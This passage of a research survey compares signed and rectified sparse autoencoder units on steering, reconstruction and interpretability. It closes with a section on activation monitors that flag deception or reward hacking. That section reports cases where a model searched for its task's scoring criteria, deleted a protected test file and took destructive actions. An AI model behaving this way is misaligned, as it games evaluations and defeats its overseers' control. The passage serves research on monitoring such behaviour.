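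On the last four tasks, the average lead over JumpReLU is only 0.01 to 0.02. The paper's table has no error bars, so a difference that small in any one setting could easily be due to chance, but leads in so many settings are harder to attribute to chance.

The gains over TopK are much larger on the first two tasks, at 32% and 22%. Both tasks involve removing units, which may mechanically favour signed units. In one of the tests of spurious correlation, a classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse, and the researcher removes the units that carry gender. Removing one signed gender unit takes out both poles, while a split pair requires two removals. A rectified SAE is therefore at a disadvantage if the test allows a fixed number of removals.

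AbsTopK's clearest task advantage is on the two most disputed tasks. Wieciech and colleagues chose not to run either one because a 2026 audit had cast doubt on their reliability.

### Steering and the difference in means

The remaining task is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. The difference in means, a simple supervised method, averages the activations over each of two sets of labelled examples and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a single direction for one chosen concept. Earlier studies had found that such directions steered models better than SAE units did.

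Zhu and colleagues steered two models towards safer behaviour and scored them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They also used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to see what the steering damaged. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
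| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

All four methods raise the safety score greatly, and their scores are similar. AbsTopK beats the better rectified SAE by 0.4 to 2.2 points on HarmBench, which has only a few hundred requests. Its advantage in preserving general knowledge is more convincing, at least on Gemma, where steering with AbsTopK lowers the MMLU score by about 1 point and steering with either rectified SAE lowers it by 3 to 4. On Qwen3-4B, the gap is 0.7 points.

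AbsTopK and the difference in means perform about equally well. The difference in means, which is supervised, has the higher safety score in three of the four settings, while AbsTopK keeps up to 0.3 points more on MMLU. According to an online summary of the conference version, Zhu and colleagues later added two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the difference in means again scored higher on HarmBench, at 92.4 against 91.3 for AbsTopK. This is still a good result for an SAE, which learns thousands of directions at once without labels.

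### Half as many signed units at six sites

Wieciech and colleagues asked whether a signed dictionary can match a rectified one with twice as many entries. They recorded activations halfway through Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The training text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

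Their rectified baseline is a one-sided version of the same gated design. They trained each design at eight strengths of the sparsity penalty with three random seeds, then interpolated between the results to compare the designs at an L0 of 64.

The table gives the result for 16,384 signed units minus the result for the rectified baseline. A positive difference in R² or a negative difference in the share of dead units favours the signed design.

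| Site | R², against 32,768 rectified units | Dead share, against 32,768 | R², against 16,384 rectified units | Dead share, against 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
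| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

Compared with the wider baseline, the signed SAE explains more variance on both MLP outputs, less on both attention outputs, and about the same in the residual streams. It has far fewer dead units at every site. On the MLP outputs, it also needs fewer active units per token than the rectified SAE to recover the same share of the loss. Recovering 75% in Pythia-1B takes about 50 active units with the signed SAE and about 59 with the rectified one. Recovering 68% in SmolLM3-3B takes 68 units with the signed SAE and 77 with the rectified one.

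The size of the signed SAE's lead over the wide baseline on Pythia's MLP output is somewhat uncertain. The main comparison implies an R² of 0.727 for the signed SAE, but later ablations (tests that change one part of a design at a time) give 0.717 for the same configuration at an L0 of about 64. The lower figure would reduce the lead from 0.016 to 0.006.

The gain on the MLP outputs remains at equal width, so it does not come from a difference in width. The losses on attention also remain, but they depend on sparsity. The signed SAE does better on attention when few units are active, up to an L0 of about 23 on Pythia-1B and 39 on SmolLM3-3B. With more active units, it falls behind by as much as 0.011 on Pythia-1B and 0.025 on SmolLM3-3B.

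The residual stream of SmolLM3-3B is the only site where the equal-width rectified SAE is better on both measures. The 0.002 difference in R² is large relative to the remaining error, because every working SAE at this site explains at least 99% of the variance. The signed SAE's squared error is 0.0025 higher than the rectified SAE's and totals no more than about 0.01, so it is higher by at least a third.

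### Why the wider baseline gains so little

Doubling the width of the rectified SAE hardly improved it. Its R² rose by about 0.001 on Pythia's MLP output and fell by 0.009 on SmolLM3's. The number of live units explains why. These approximate counts for the MLP and attention outputs are calculated from the reported shares of dead units.

| Site | Live units, 16,384 signed | Live units, 16,384 rectified | Live units, 32,768 rectified |
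|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | 16,400 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | 7,000 | 2,700 | 2,600 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | 16,400 | 7,900 | 5,900 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | 11,100 | 1,800 | 1,900 |

Almost all of the wider rectified SAE's extra 16,384 entries were dead, and in both residual streams it had fewer live units than the narrower one. The headline comparison is therefore not between one signed unit and two working rectified units. On the MLP outputs, the signed SAE has half as many entries as the wider rectified SAE but two to three times as many live units.

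This weakens the result as evidence that signed units save space by merging opposite poles. The signed design did make much better use of its entries under this training procedure, but the experiment did not include a rectified SAE that kept all 32,768 units alive, which might explain more variance than either model tested.

Signed units may remain in use for a simpler reason than merging. A rectified unit learns only from inputs that activate it, so one that starts out pointing away from anything useful gets no training signal to change its direction. A signed unit in the same position can still learn by using its negative side.

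The usage figures for Pythia's MLP output fit this explanation. Wieciech and colleagues counted how many of the 16,384 signed units were active on at least 32 held-out tokens on each side. About 64% met this threshold on the positive side, and only 28% met it on both. Since nearly all the units were alive, most of the 36% that fell short on the positive side were presumably active mainly on the negative side. A large majority of the units were thus active mainly on one side, and many of them would have needed the opposite decoder direction in a rectified dictionary.

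Two-sided use was more common on SmolLM3's MLP output, where 77% of units passed the test on both sides. This site also had the largest gain in R². At the sites where the signed design lost, between 8% and 32% of units passed on both sides. This pattern suggests that two-sided use helps reconstruction, but it comes from only six sites, and Pythia's MLP output had a clear gain even though only 28% of its units passed on both sides.

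The training settings also differed. Wieciech and colleagues tuned the starting width of the signed SAE's dead zone separately for each site, and the rectified design has no equivalent setting. They also held the signed thresholds fixed for the first 18% of training, while the rectified baseline had a much shorter warm-up.

The starting width matters a good deal on Pythia's MLP output. These results are for 32,768 signed units, with the rectified SAE of the same width for comparison:

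| Design | Starting half-width of the dead zone | R² | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.001 | 0.715 | 27% |
| Signed | 0.01 | 0.733 | 1.8% |
| Signed | 0.1 (the main setting) | 0.741 | 0.8% |
| Signed | 1.0 | 0.744 | 7.8% |
| Rectified | none | 0.711 | 74% |

With the smallest starting value, the advantage in R² shrinks from 0.030 to 0.004. The advantage in dead units remains large with every setting, so it is the more robust finding at this site. But on SmolLM3's MLP output, the signed SAE achieved its largest gain in R² with that same starting value, so a small starting value does not always reduce the advantage.

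Giving both sides of the signed design the same gain changed R² by only 0.0015, so separate gains matter much less than the sign. The second reconstruction, which trains the gates, matters much more than the sign, and removing it left about two active units per token and 98% of the dictionary dead.

### A training collapse in one residual stream

In the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, the full-width signed SAE had an average R² of −0.006 at an L0 of 64, slightly worse than always outputting the average activation. Every other design at this site had an R² of at least 0.99. The language model's prediction loss reached 10.25 in the worst run, where the SAE recovered only 17.5% of the loss.

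Wieciech and colleagues reviewed the training records and found that the problem began when the thresholds started to change. Training held the thresholds fixed for 80,000 steps, and in the typical run the error began its lasting rise 8 steps after that period ended. They then ran 12 more full-length trials to test possible causes, and all 12 collapsed. Ending the fixed period earlier, leaving it out, or reducing the weight on the second reconstruction did not help.

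Training periodically gives dead units in all these SAEs a new direction. In the runs that collapsed, the revived units kept their old thresholds. When training also reset the thresholds, no run collapsed. Width was not the cause, because narrower signed SAEs also collapsed in early trials.

Wieciech and colleagues recommend threshold resets together with a narrow starting dead zone. The evidence is stronger at half width, where all 48 full-length runs were stable. At full width, the 16 runs with resets lasted at most half as long as normal training. None collapsed, but 4 had long periods of raised error.

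In the main comparison, the half-width result for this site uses the remedy and the full-width result does not, so the difference in stability between them is not a reason to prefer a smaller dictionary. The problem may be specific to activations with an unusually large range, like those at this site, because the other five sites trained stably without resets.

### Conflicting results for AbsTopK

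Wieciech and colleagues also trained AbsTopK SAEs, which reconstructed Pythia's MLP output worse than the rectified baseline did. All the SAEs in this table have 32,768 units and an L0 of 64.

| Design | Signed | R² | Loss recovered | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gated | yes | 0.741 | 78.5% | 0.8% |
| Hybrid of AbsTopK and signed gated | yes | 0.724 | 77.3% | 41% |
| Rectified gated | no | 0.711 | 76.1% | 74% |
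| AbsTopK | yes | 0.666 | 74.6% | 0% |

This does not directly contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU but not with a gated SAE. The main comparison by Wieciech and colleagues includes a gated baseline but no TopK or JumpReLU, so AbsTopK could be better than TopK and still worse than a rectified gated SAE. Together, the results suggest that other parts of an SAE's design can matter more for reconstruction than whether its units are signed.

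The table also shows that the number of dead units is a poor predictor of reconstruction quality. AbsTopK has all 32,768 units alive but explains less variance than a rectified SAE with about 8,600 live units. AbsTopK also doesn't always keep its units alive. On Pythia's attention output, half of them were dead with 64 active per token, and 72.5% were dead with 16.

Two differences between the designs could explain the low R². First, AbsTopK uses exactly 64 active units on every token, while a gated SAE can use 30 on an easy token and 100 on a hard one, as long as the average is 64. Second, both gated designs reuse the decoder directions to compute their scores, while AbsTopK learns separate encoder directions.

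The hybrid selects its 64 active units as AbsTopK does, but it reads along the decoder directions and computes activation sizes as the signed gated SAE does. Its R² of 0.724 is higher than the rectified baseline's, so neither signed activations nor a fixed number of active units is enough to explain why AbsTopK does so badly here.

That leaves the encoder and the way AbsTopK trains. A separate encoder can copy the decoder directions, so AbsTopK should be able to represent something close to the hybrid. Its lower score is more likely a failure of training than a limit of the design. Zhu and colleagues trained on about 123 million activation vectors in batches of 4,096. For Pythia-1B, Wieciech and colleagues trained on about 58 million in batches of 256. Either difference might have lowered AbsTopK's score.

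Comparing signed and rectified units under common conditions would require both versions of the same encoder, trained in the same way. The January 2025 release of Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a public collection built for comparing SAE designs, does not include such a pair. It offers seven designs, including TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs, at three widths and six levels of sparsity, but all seven are rectified.

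## Whether the two sides of a unit are opposites

A signed SAE can reconstruct activations well even if the positive and negative sides of its units are unrelated. Researchers have used two tests to check whether the sides are opposites. They compared the text on which each side is active and mostly found unrelated content. They also pushed units up and down, which usually had opposite effects on the model's predictions.

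### A unit for "man" and "woman"

The best-known example of a two-sided unit comes from Zhu and colleagues, who wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they say "man" or "woman". Unit 15741 of an AbsTopK SAE is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in all three pairs shown in their conference slides.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain in the 2025 paper or the slides how they chose this unit or how many others they tried. In the 2025 experiments, only the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B are large enough to contain a unit with this number, and the smaller of these has 36,864 units. A search through that many units could probably find one that separates almost any two words. The probability that a random direction gives two vectors opposite signs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If the vectors for "man" and "woman" had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the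 angle would be 26 degrees and the probability 14%. An AbsTopK unit must also have one of the k largest scores on both words, which is a much stricter condition, but there are tens of thousands of candidates.

The sentence pairs also test only one contrast. If unit 15741 were negative on dates as well as on "woman", these sentences would not reveal it. The example shows that a signed unit can separate two opposites, but not how many units do so.

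Wieciech and colleagues also examined selected units, the 64 with the largest activations in each of six dictionaries. They called a unit bipolar if the peak on its weaker side was at least a third of the peak on its stronger side. Twelve of the 64 met this standard at Pythia-1B's attention output, five in its residual stream, three at SmolLM3-3B's attention output, and at most one at each of the other sites.

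One of the twelve is positive in a passage about Parent Revolution, an education lobby group, and negative on text about media that Rupert Murdoch owns. These are not opposites in any ordinary sense. The negative example is about Wireless Generation, an education-technology company, so both sides may come from articles on the same subject. An AI assistant wrote the descriptions after seeing the strongest activations on each side, and Wieciech and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

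### A blinded audit of 150 units

After submitting their paper, Wieciech and colleagues ran a much better test. They sampled 150 units that were active on both sides, 25 from each of their six half-width signed dictionaries. The sampled units differed in how evenly they used the two signs, how often they were active and how well calibrated their outputs were. They fixed the random seed before looking at any text.

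Two frontier language models served as judges. For each unit, a judge saw 12 passages from one side and 12 from the other, with the activating token highlighted and up to 31 tokens of context before and after it. Eight of each side's 12 passages had its strongest activations, and the other four were chosen at random from the rest of its active tokens. The passages carried no labels or activation sizes, and the order and the assignment of signs varied independently between judges. Each judge first described the two sides and then chose one of four relations: coherent opposition, the same subject without opposition, unrelated content, or unclear.

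The judges also saw several kinds of control without knowing which they were:

- 30 random pairings of sides from different units;
- 30 signed units from AbsTopK SAEs;
- 30 pairs of rectified units from gated SAEs, matched so that their decoder directions were as close to opposite as possible;
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one unit;
- 10 items with a known correct answer.

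| What the judges compared | Share with unrelated content |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a signed gated unit | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK unit | 59% |
| Two near-antipodal rectified units | 63% |
| Sides of two random units | 65% |

The judges found coherent opposition in only 2 of the 135 signed gated units on which there was a consensus (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%), and in none of the random pairings. Wieciech and colleagues had predicted that signed units would do better than random pairings, but the results did not support this.

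The agreement between judges was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two judges who agreed on 70% of items when chance would give 40% would have a kappa of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Both judges correctly identified all four clear opposites among the items with known answers, so they could recognise obvious opposition. But when both sets of passages came from the same side of a unit, they called them related only 75% of the time. Either the judges missed some connections or some sides had no consistent content.

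The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result, because both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the signed units. If the two cases of opposition belong to that group, they make up about 4% of it. The audit therefore shows that nameable opposites are rare, but it can't rule out opposites that the model uses and a reader would find hard to name. The comparison with random pairings adds less, because finding no opposites in 30 pairings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

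One of the exceptions is a unit in Pythia's residual stream that separates concrete, countable nouns from abstract plural nouns. Both judges described this contrast independently. It is a real axis, though few people would think to look for it.

Frequent use of both signs also doesn't show that a unit's two sides are opposites. On Pythia's MLP output, every AbsTopK unit was active often enough on both sides to pass the test that 28% of signed gated units passed, but the judges found the two sides of most AbsTopK units unrelated.

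### Why unrelated features share a unit

Wieciech and colleagues write that, in hindsight, this result was predictable from the training objective. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units, regardless of what the units mean.

Suppose a dictionary has two entries left for three features: Hebrew script, Python syntax and invoices. All three are equally common, have size 1 and never occur together. The Hebrew and Python directions have a cosine similarity of c, which is zero or negative, and the invoice direction is at right angles to both. The dictionary has two reasonable options:

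1. Give Hebrew and Python an entry each and leave out invoices. The loss is the whole squared length of the invoice feature, which is 1.
2. Put Hebrew and Python on opposite sides of one signed unit and give invoices the other entry. The shared unit loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of each feature's squared length, so the total loss is 1 + c.

Sharing is better whenever c is negative. At c = −0.2, it reduces the loss from 1 to 0.8, although the two directions are only about 102 degrees apart.

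Using the two sides of a signed unit for different features works only if the features rarely occur together. When both are present at equal strength, they cancel along the shared direction, so the unit outputs zero and misses both.

True opposites often meet this condition, but so do many pairs of unrelated features. Most features are active on less than 1% of tokens, so nearly any two will seldom occur together. Among 16,384 features there are about 134 million possible pairs. Even if every feature had an opposite, only 8,192 of those pairs, or about one in 16,000, would be opposites. Training could therefore combine far more pairs of unrelated features than pairs of opposites.

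### Where opposite concepts point

The directions of opposite concepts are probably often not exactly opposite, which makes the concepts less natural partners in a signed unit. For example, "man" and "woman" differ in gender but share almost everything else. Let P be the part they share and G the gender vector at right angles to it, so that "man" is P + G and "woman" is P − G. If P has length 2 and G has length 1, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, so they point in broadly similar directions.

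As with the tilted pressure directions, sparsity favours a separate unit for each word, and neither unit needs a negative side. A "person" unit and a signed gender unit would both be active on either word, and their activation sizes would add up to 3. A unit for "man" alone would need an activation of only √5, or about 2.24.

Dorrell argues that whenever a dictionary uses two units to fit an activation vector, a single unit pointing straight at that vector could fit it equally well with less total activation. If enough units are available, the best dictionary therefore has one for each ray, meaning each direction in which data extend from the reference vector b. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 units on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, only four units became active, one for each arm. By this argument, two units are antipodal only when data lie on exactly opposite sides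 of b.

The number of active units per token may partly explain why the "man" and "woman" example differs from the audit. For the two models whose dictionaries could contain unit 15741, Zhu and colleagues used 230 and 256 active units per token, enough to represent a person and a gender separately. The dictionaries in the audit used about 64, which favors combining the two.

The best evidence about released dictionaries is indirect. Sun and colleagues found that a unit's score for having an antipodal partner rises strongly with how often the unit is active, for both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Units for ordinary concepts are rarely active, so they are less likely to have an antipodal partner. But the score covers all units, not just those that represent opposite concepts. A direct test would find the units for pairs of opposite concepts and measure the cosine similarity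 of each pair's decoder directions.

Most of the antipodal pairs that Sun and colleagues could explain carry information relevant to nearly every token. Some directions track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph. The combined activation of one pair in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B closely tracks the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty. In a pair from an early layer, one unit is active on words that carry much of the meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequently active units, so the rest may be different.

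These pairs reflect real variation in the model's activations. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequently active units from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, almost no frequently active units appeared. Dorrell's model also predicts that b will lie at the median of a variable that is rarely at rest, so neither member of a pair should be active more than half the time. This agrees with the 10% to 50% range that Sun and colleagues report.

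Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues also found that the pairs disappear in AbsTopK SAEs. Signed units therefore seem to merge the two sides of a variable when those sides are antipodal. The variables most likely to have antipodal sides are general quantities such as position and uncertainty, rather than the pairs of opposite concepts that first motivated signed units.

### Pushing a unit up and down

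The model may use an opposition that a judge reading passages cannot describe, so Wieciech and colleagues also tested how units affect the model's output. They used 146 of their 150 signed units and 12 new passages for each.

Wieciech and colleagues changed one unit at a time, trying seven target activations for each, from strongly negative to strongly positive. To move a unit from its current activation a to a target a*, they added (a* − a)w to the activation vector, where w is the unit's decoder direction, and left everything else unchanged. For example, suppose the pressure unit is at +0.5, and its extreme values in ordinary text are +2 and −1.5. Setting it to +2 adds 1.5w, and setting it to −1.5 subtracts 2w.

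For each of the two extreme targets, they recorded how much the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their sign-consistency score is the correlation between these two lists of changes, multiplied by −1. In a vocabulary of three tokens, raising a unit might change the log-probabilities by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. If lowering it changes them by −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, the correlation is −1 and the score is +1. If raising and lowering the unit produce the same changes, the score is −1.

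| Edit | Sign-consistency score |
|---|---|
| One signed gated unit, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the site |
| One signed gated unit, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80, depending on the site |
| One AbsTopK unit | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random direction, with pushes of the same length | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Near-antipodal pair of rectified units, driven in opposition | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The average for signed gated units was 0.83, and the effects changed steadily as the target moved from one extreme to the other. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that adjusting one signed unit causes graded effects in both directions, whereas adjusting a pair of opposite rectified units does not.

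### Would any vector do the same?

Both pushes on a signed unit use the same vector, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Any smooth function that responds to a direction at all will respond in opposite ways to small enough steps forwards and backwards along it. A high score might therefore come from this property of smooth functions rather than from anything the unit has learned.

We can check this by splitting the changes into a part L that reverses with the push and a part Q that does not:

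- change after a push up = L + Q
- change after a push down = −L + Q

Q includes any general damage that a large push does in either direction. If L and Q are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, then

score = (variance of L − variance of Q) / (variance of L + variance of Q).

The reversing part's share of the variance is then (1 + score)/2. This share is about 92% for the signed units, whose average score is 0.83, and between 26% and 33% for the random directions. For small pushes, L grows in proportion to the size of the push and Q grows with its square, so smaller pushes should give higher scores.

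The random-direction control shows that the arithmetic alone does not guarantee a high score at this size of push. The model must also respond strongly to the direction. A random direction probably has little systematic effect on the output, so L is small and other changes dominate. Rounding errors could also contribute. If an edit had almost no effect, both lists of changes would contain the rounding error of the same unedited run, which alone would produce a score of −0.5, close to the random directions' scores.

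But the control doesn't show that two-sided units are special. The directions in a trained dictionary should affect the model more than random ones, whether or not the units are signed. The edit never uses the unit's encoder, so a researcher could run the same test on a rectified unit for Hebrew script by adding and subtracting its decoder direction. If that also scored about 0.8, the test would be measuring how strongly and how linearly the model responds to a direction. This would be a better control than random directions, and easy to run.

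Another problem with the comparison is that the rectified pairs' low scores suggest their decoder directions were far from opposite. If the directions had been exactly opposite, driving the two units in opposition would have added and subtracted the same vector, as a signed unit does, and the pairs should have scored as high as signed units. The matching procedure picks the best available partners, which may be poor ones, and the account of the experiment gives no cosine similarities for them. The result is a reason not to treat any two roughly opposed units as one axis, but it is not evidence against true split pairs.

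By comparison, most of the frequently active units that Sun and colleagues studied have nearly exact partners. For several pairs in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, steering towards either member reliably moved the model's text in the matching direction.

### A control without a concept

In that experiment, though, the same two poles had different meanings in different passages. In one passage, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

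Sun and colleagues had the model continue a passage without steering, then with steering towards each member of a pair. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to example text that activated one member or the other, or whether this was unclear. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. These directions give two-way control within a passage, but neither pole has a fixed meaning that could be put in a label. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use them to track which of the current topics is active, although they do not rule out a general property that is hard to describe.

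A unit can also give two-way control when only one side has a stable meaning. At the end of a language model, each token's score is roughly the dot product of the activation vector and that token's output vector. Pushing along a unit's direction therefore raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point the same way and lowers the scores of those that point the other way. Pushing backwards does the reverse, so it raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point away from the unit, whatever those tokens mean.

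The tokens that a unit promotes and suppresses can be unrelated, as in one unit on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE units. The unit comes from a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 entries. Its decoder direction most strongly promotes "Negative" (0.59) and "sentiment" (0.58). It most strongly suppresses "trône" (−0.40) and "règne" (−0.38), French for "throne" and "reign", and the English "hips" (−0.38). The ten most suppressed tokens listed do not include "positive", and the direction promotes "(+)" at 0.56. Reversing this unit would flip its effect on all these tokens without producing positive sentiment. This single example doesn't show how common such units are.

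The two sides of a signed gated unit are often more like two detectors that share a decoder direction than readings on one scale. In Wieciech and colleagues' half-width dictionaries, the median width of the dead zone was 7 to 12 standard deviations of the gate value, depending on the site. Activations on the two sides therefore come from very different inputs. When a unit becomes active, its output typically jumps to between 19% and 66% of its usual size. Setting the unit to a very small value can still change the model's predictions smoothly, but the encoder would seldom produce such a value.

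In most cases, one description cannot cover both signs of a unit. The audit is the most direct evidence for this, because two sides with unrelated content need separate descriptions. The evidence about a model's own neurons is less specific. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description per neuron is often too vague, because many neurons respond to several distinct kinds of text. Its method drafts explanations from the text that activates a neuron most strongly, breaks them into simpler parts and groups those parts by meaning. This supports using more than one description per neuron, but not necessarily one per sign, since a single side can also have several meanings.

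Researchers should now be able to afford a large test of whether neurons' positive and negative activations represent opposites. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a language model with only 8 billion parameters can write such descriptions. Researchers could have such a model describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, then count how often blinded judges rate the two descriptions as opposites.

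## What each design does to a monitor

An unreliable label does the most harm when someone relies on the unit to raise an alarm. A monitor built on a dictionary reads chosen units while a model runs and flags the text when an activation crosses a threshold. Whether the dictionary uses signed units or split pairs affects how the builder sets that threshold, how readings combine over a long transcript, and what an alarm means.

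### Monitors and audits in use

Interest in such monitors has grown because a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards monitoring internal activations.

Anthropic describes a large monitor of this kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline used contrasting pairs of texts to find SAE units for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The team regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any on which a unit's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning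 groups. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" unit activated while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its task.

For most of these concepts, only one pole is a concern. A monitor has to flag deception, for example, but not an unusual amount of honesty.

A second investigation in the same system card, into destructive actions such as deleting files without permission, gives a less one-sided picture. Anthropic used directions for emotions and personality traits, which it obtained by contrasting activations on different texts, not from an SAE. Before destructive actions, readings were higher for positive emotions and lower for negative emotions and rigour than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. Steering an earlier version of the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often.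 Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

Both poles of an emotional axis may therefore be worth monitoring. Distress was on the list of concepts to watch, but an alarm for distress alone would miss the calm that preceded destructive actions. The readings for rigour were lower, so a monitor also has to detect falls.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes (classifiers that read activations) that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Here too, the concern is whether one behaviour is present. The same kind of direction can have one meaningful end or two, depending on the examples used to build it. Anthropic built a direction for evaluation awareness by comparing prompts that call a situation a test with prompts that describe the same situation without saying so. Its low end represents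 the absence of that framing, not an opposite belief. By contrast, one of the control directions in the same work came from sentences about opposite events, a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

Dictionary units also help with audits, where an investigator does not know in advance what to look for. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier audits, including one from 2025, that examined whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective with behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools. Anthropic experimented with SAE units in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In the white-box analysis reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator instead read descriptions from a network that translates activations into ordinary language.

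### What a reading of zero means

Someone watching only a rectified unit for high pressure cannot tell whether the text is about low pressure or not about pressure at all, because the unit reads zero in both cases. A live unit for low pressure resolves the ambiguity, as does a signed unit that represents both high and low pressure.

The builder of a rectified monitor therefore has to check that the other pole has a working unit. Training may not have produced one because the pole was rare, or the unit may be dead. The simplest check is to run the SAE on a few dozen sentences about low pressure and see whether any unit responds consistently. A signed unit needs the same check, since many signed units are active mainly on one side.

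Finding every relevant unit inactive is still weak evidence that a concept is absent. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. A separate tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model was reasoning about how a grader would respond, but Anthropic found no SAE unit that showed this. Anthropic suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned one.

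A rectified unit's score before ReLU still carries some information about the opposite pole. Anyone who runs the encoder can save the pressure unit's score of −1.5 on the soft tyre before ReLU turns it into zero. That score is less reliable than a signed activation, however, because all negative scores have the same effect on the reconstruction. Training therefore does not push −1.5 to reflect low pressure rather than interference from other concepts.

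A fall in rigour is harder to detect with either design if the rigour unit is usually at zero. A rectified unit cannot go lower, and a signed unit should go negative only for the opposite of rigour, such as carelessness. A monitor can detect a mere reduction only if the unit is normally active on that kind of text and the threshold is set between zero and the unit's usual level.

### Thresholds for one pole and two

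Watching a second pole makes a monitor less sensitive to the first if the total rate of false alarms stays fixed. For example, suppose readings on ordinary text follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the builder accepts a false alarm on 1% of them.

If only high values matter, the threshold is 2.33, because 1% of the distribution lies above it. If both poles matter equally, each side gets 0.5% and the thresholds are ±2.58. If an event raises the reading by 3, the one-sided monitor catches it when 3 plus the noise exceeds 2.33, which happens 75% of the time. The two-sided monitor catches it 66% of the time.

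The builder can also divide the false alarms unequally:

| What the monitor watches | Thresholds | Detection of a shift of +3 | Detection of a shift of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High side only | 2.33 | 75% | almost never |
| Both sides, 0.5% each | 2.58 and −2.58 | 66% | 66% |
| High side 0.8%, low side 0.2% | 2.41 and −2.88 | 72% | 55% |

With these figures, watching only the high side detects more events if at least 89% of them are high shifts (0.664/0.750 = 0.89, using less rounded detection rates). Otherwise, splitting the false alarms equally between the two sides detects more. This calculation treats missed events on either side as equally bad. If low pressure is rare but much more dangerous, a threshold for it may still be worthwhile.

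The loss of sensitivity comes from monitoring both poles, so it is the same for both designs. A signed unit with two thresholds raises the same alarms on the same tokens as an ideal split pair with one threshold per unit. A builder who cares only about the positive side of a signed unit can ignore its negative values and use a threshold of 2.33.

The second pole matters less when a monitor has many units. If a monitor covers 100 independent units, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one alarm goes off on 63% of ordinary readings (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). Bringing the total back to 1% requires a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations per unit when checking one side, or 3.89 when checking both. The monitor then catches a shift of 3 standard deviations in one unit 24% of the time with the one-sided threshold and 19% with the two-sided one. Most of the lost sensitivity comes from the number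 of units, which is a good reason to choose a short list of concepts.

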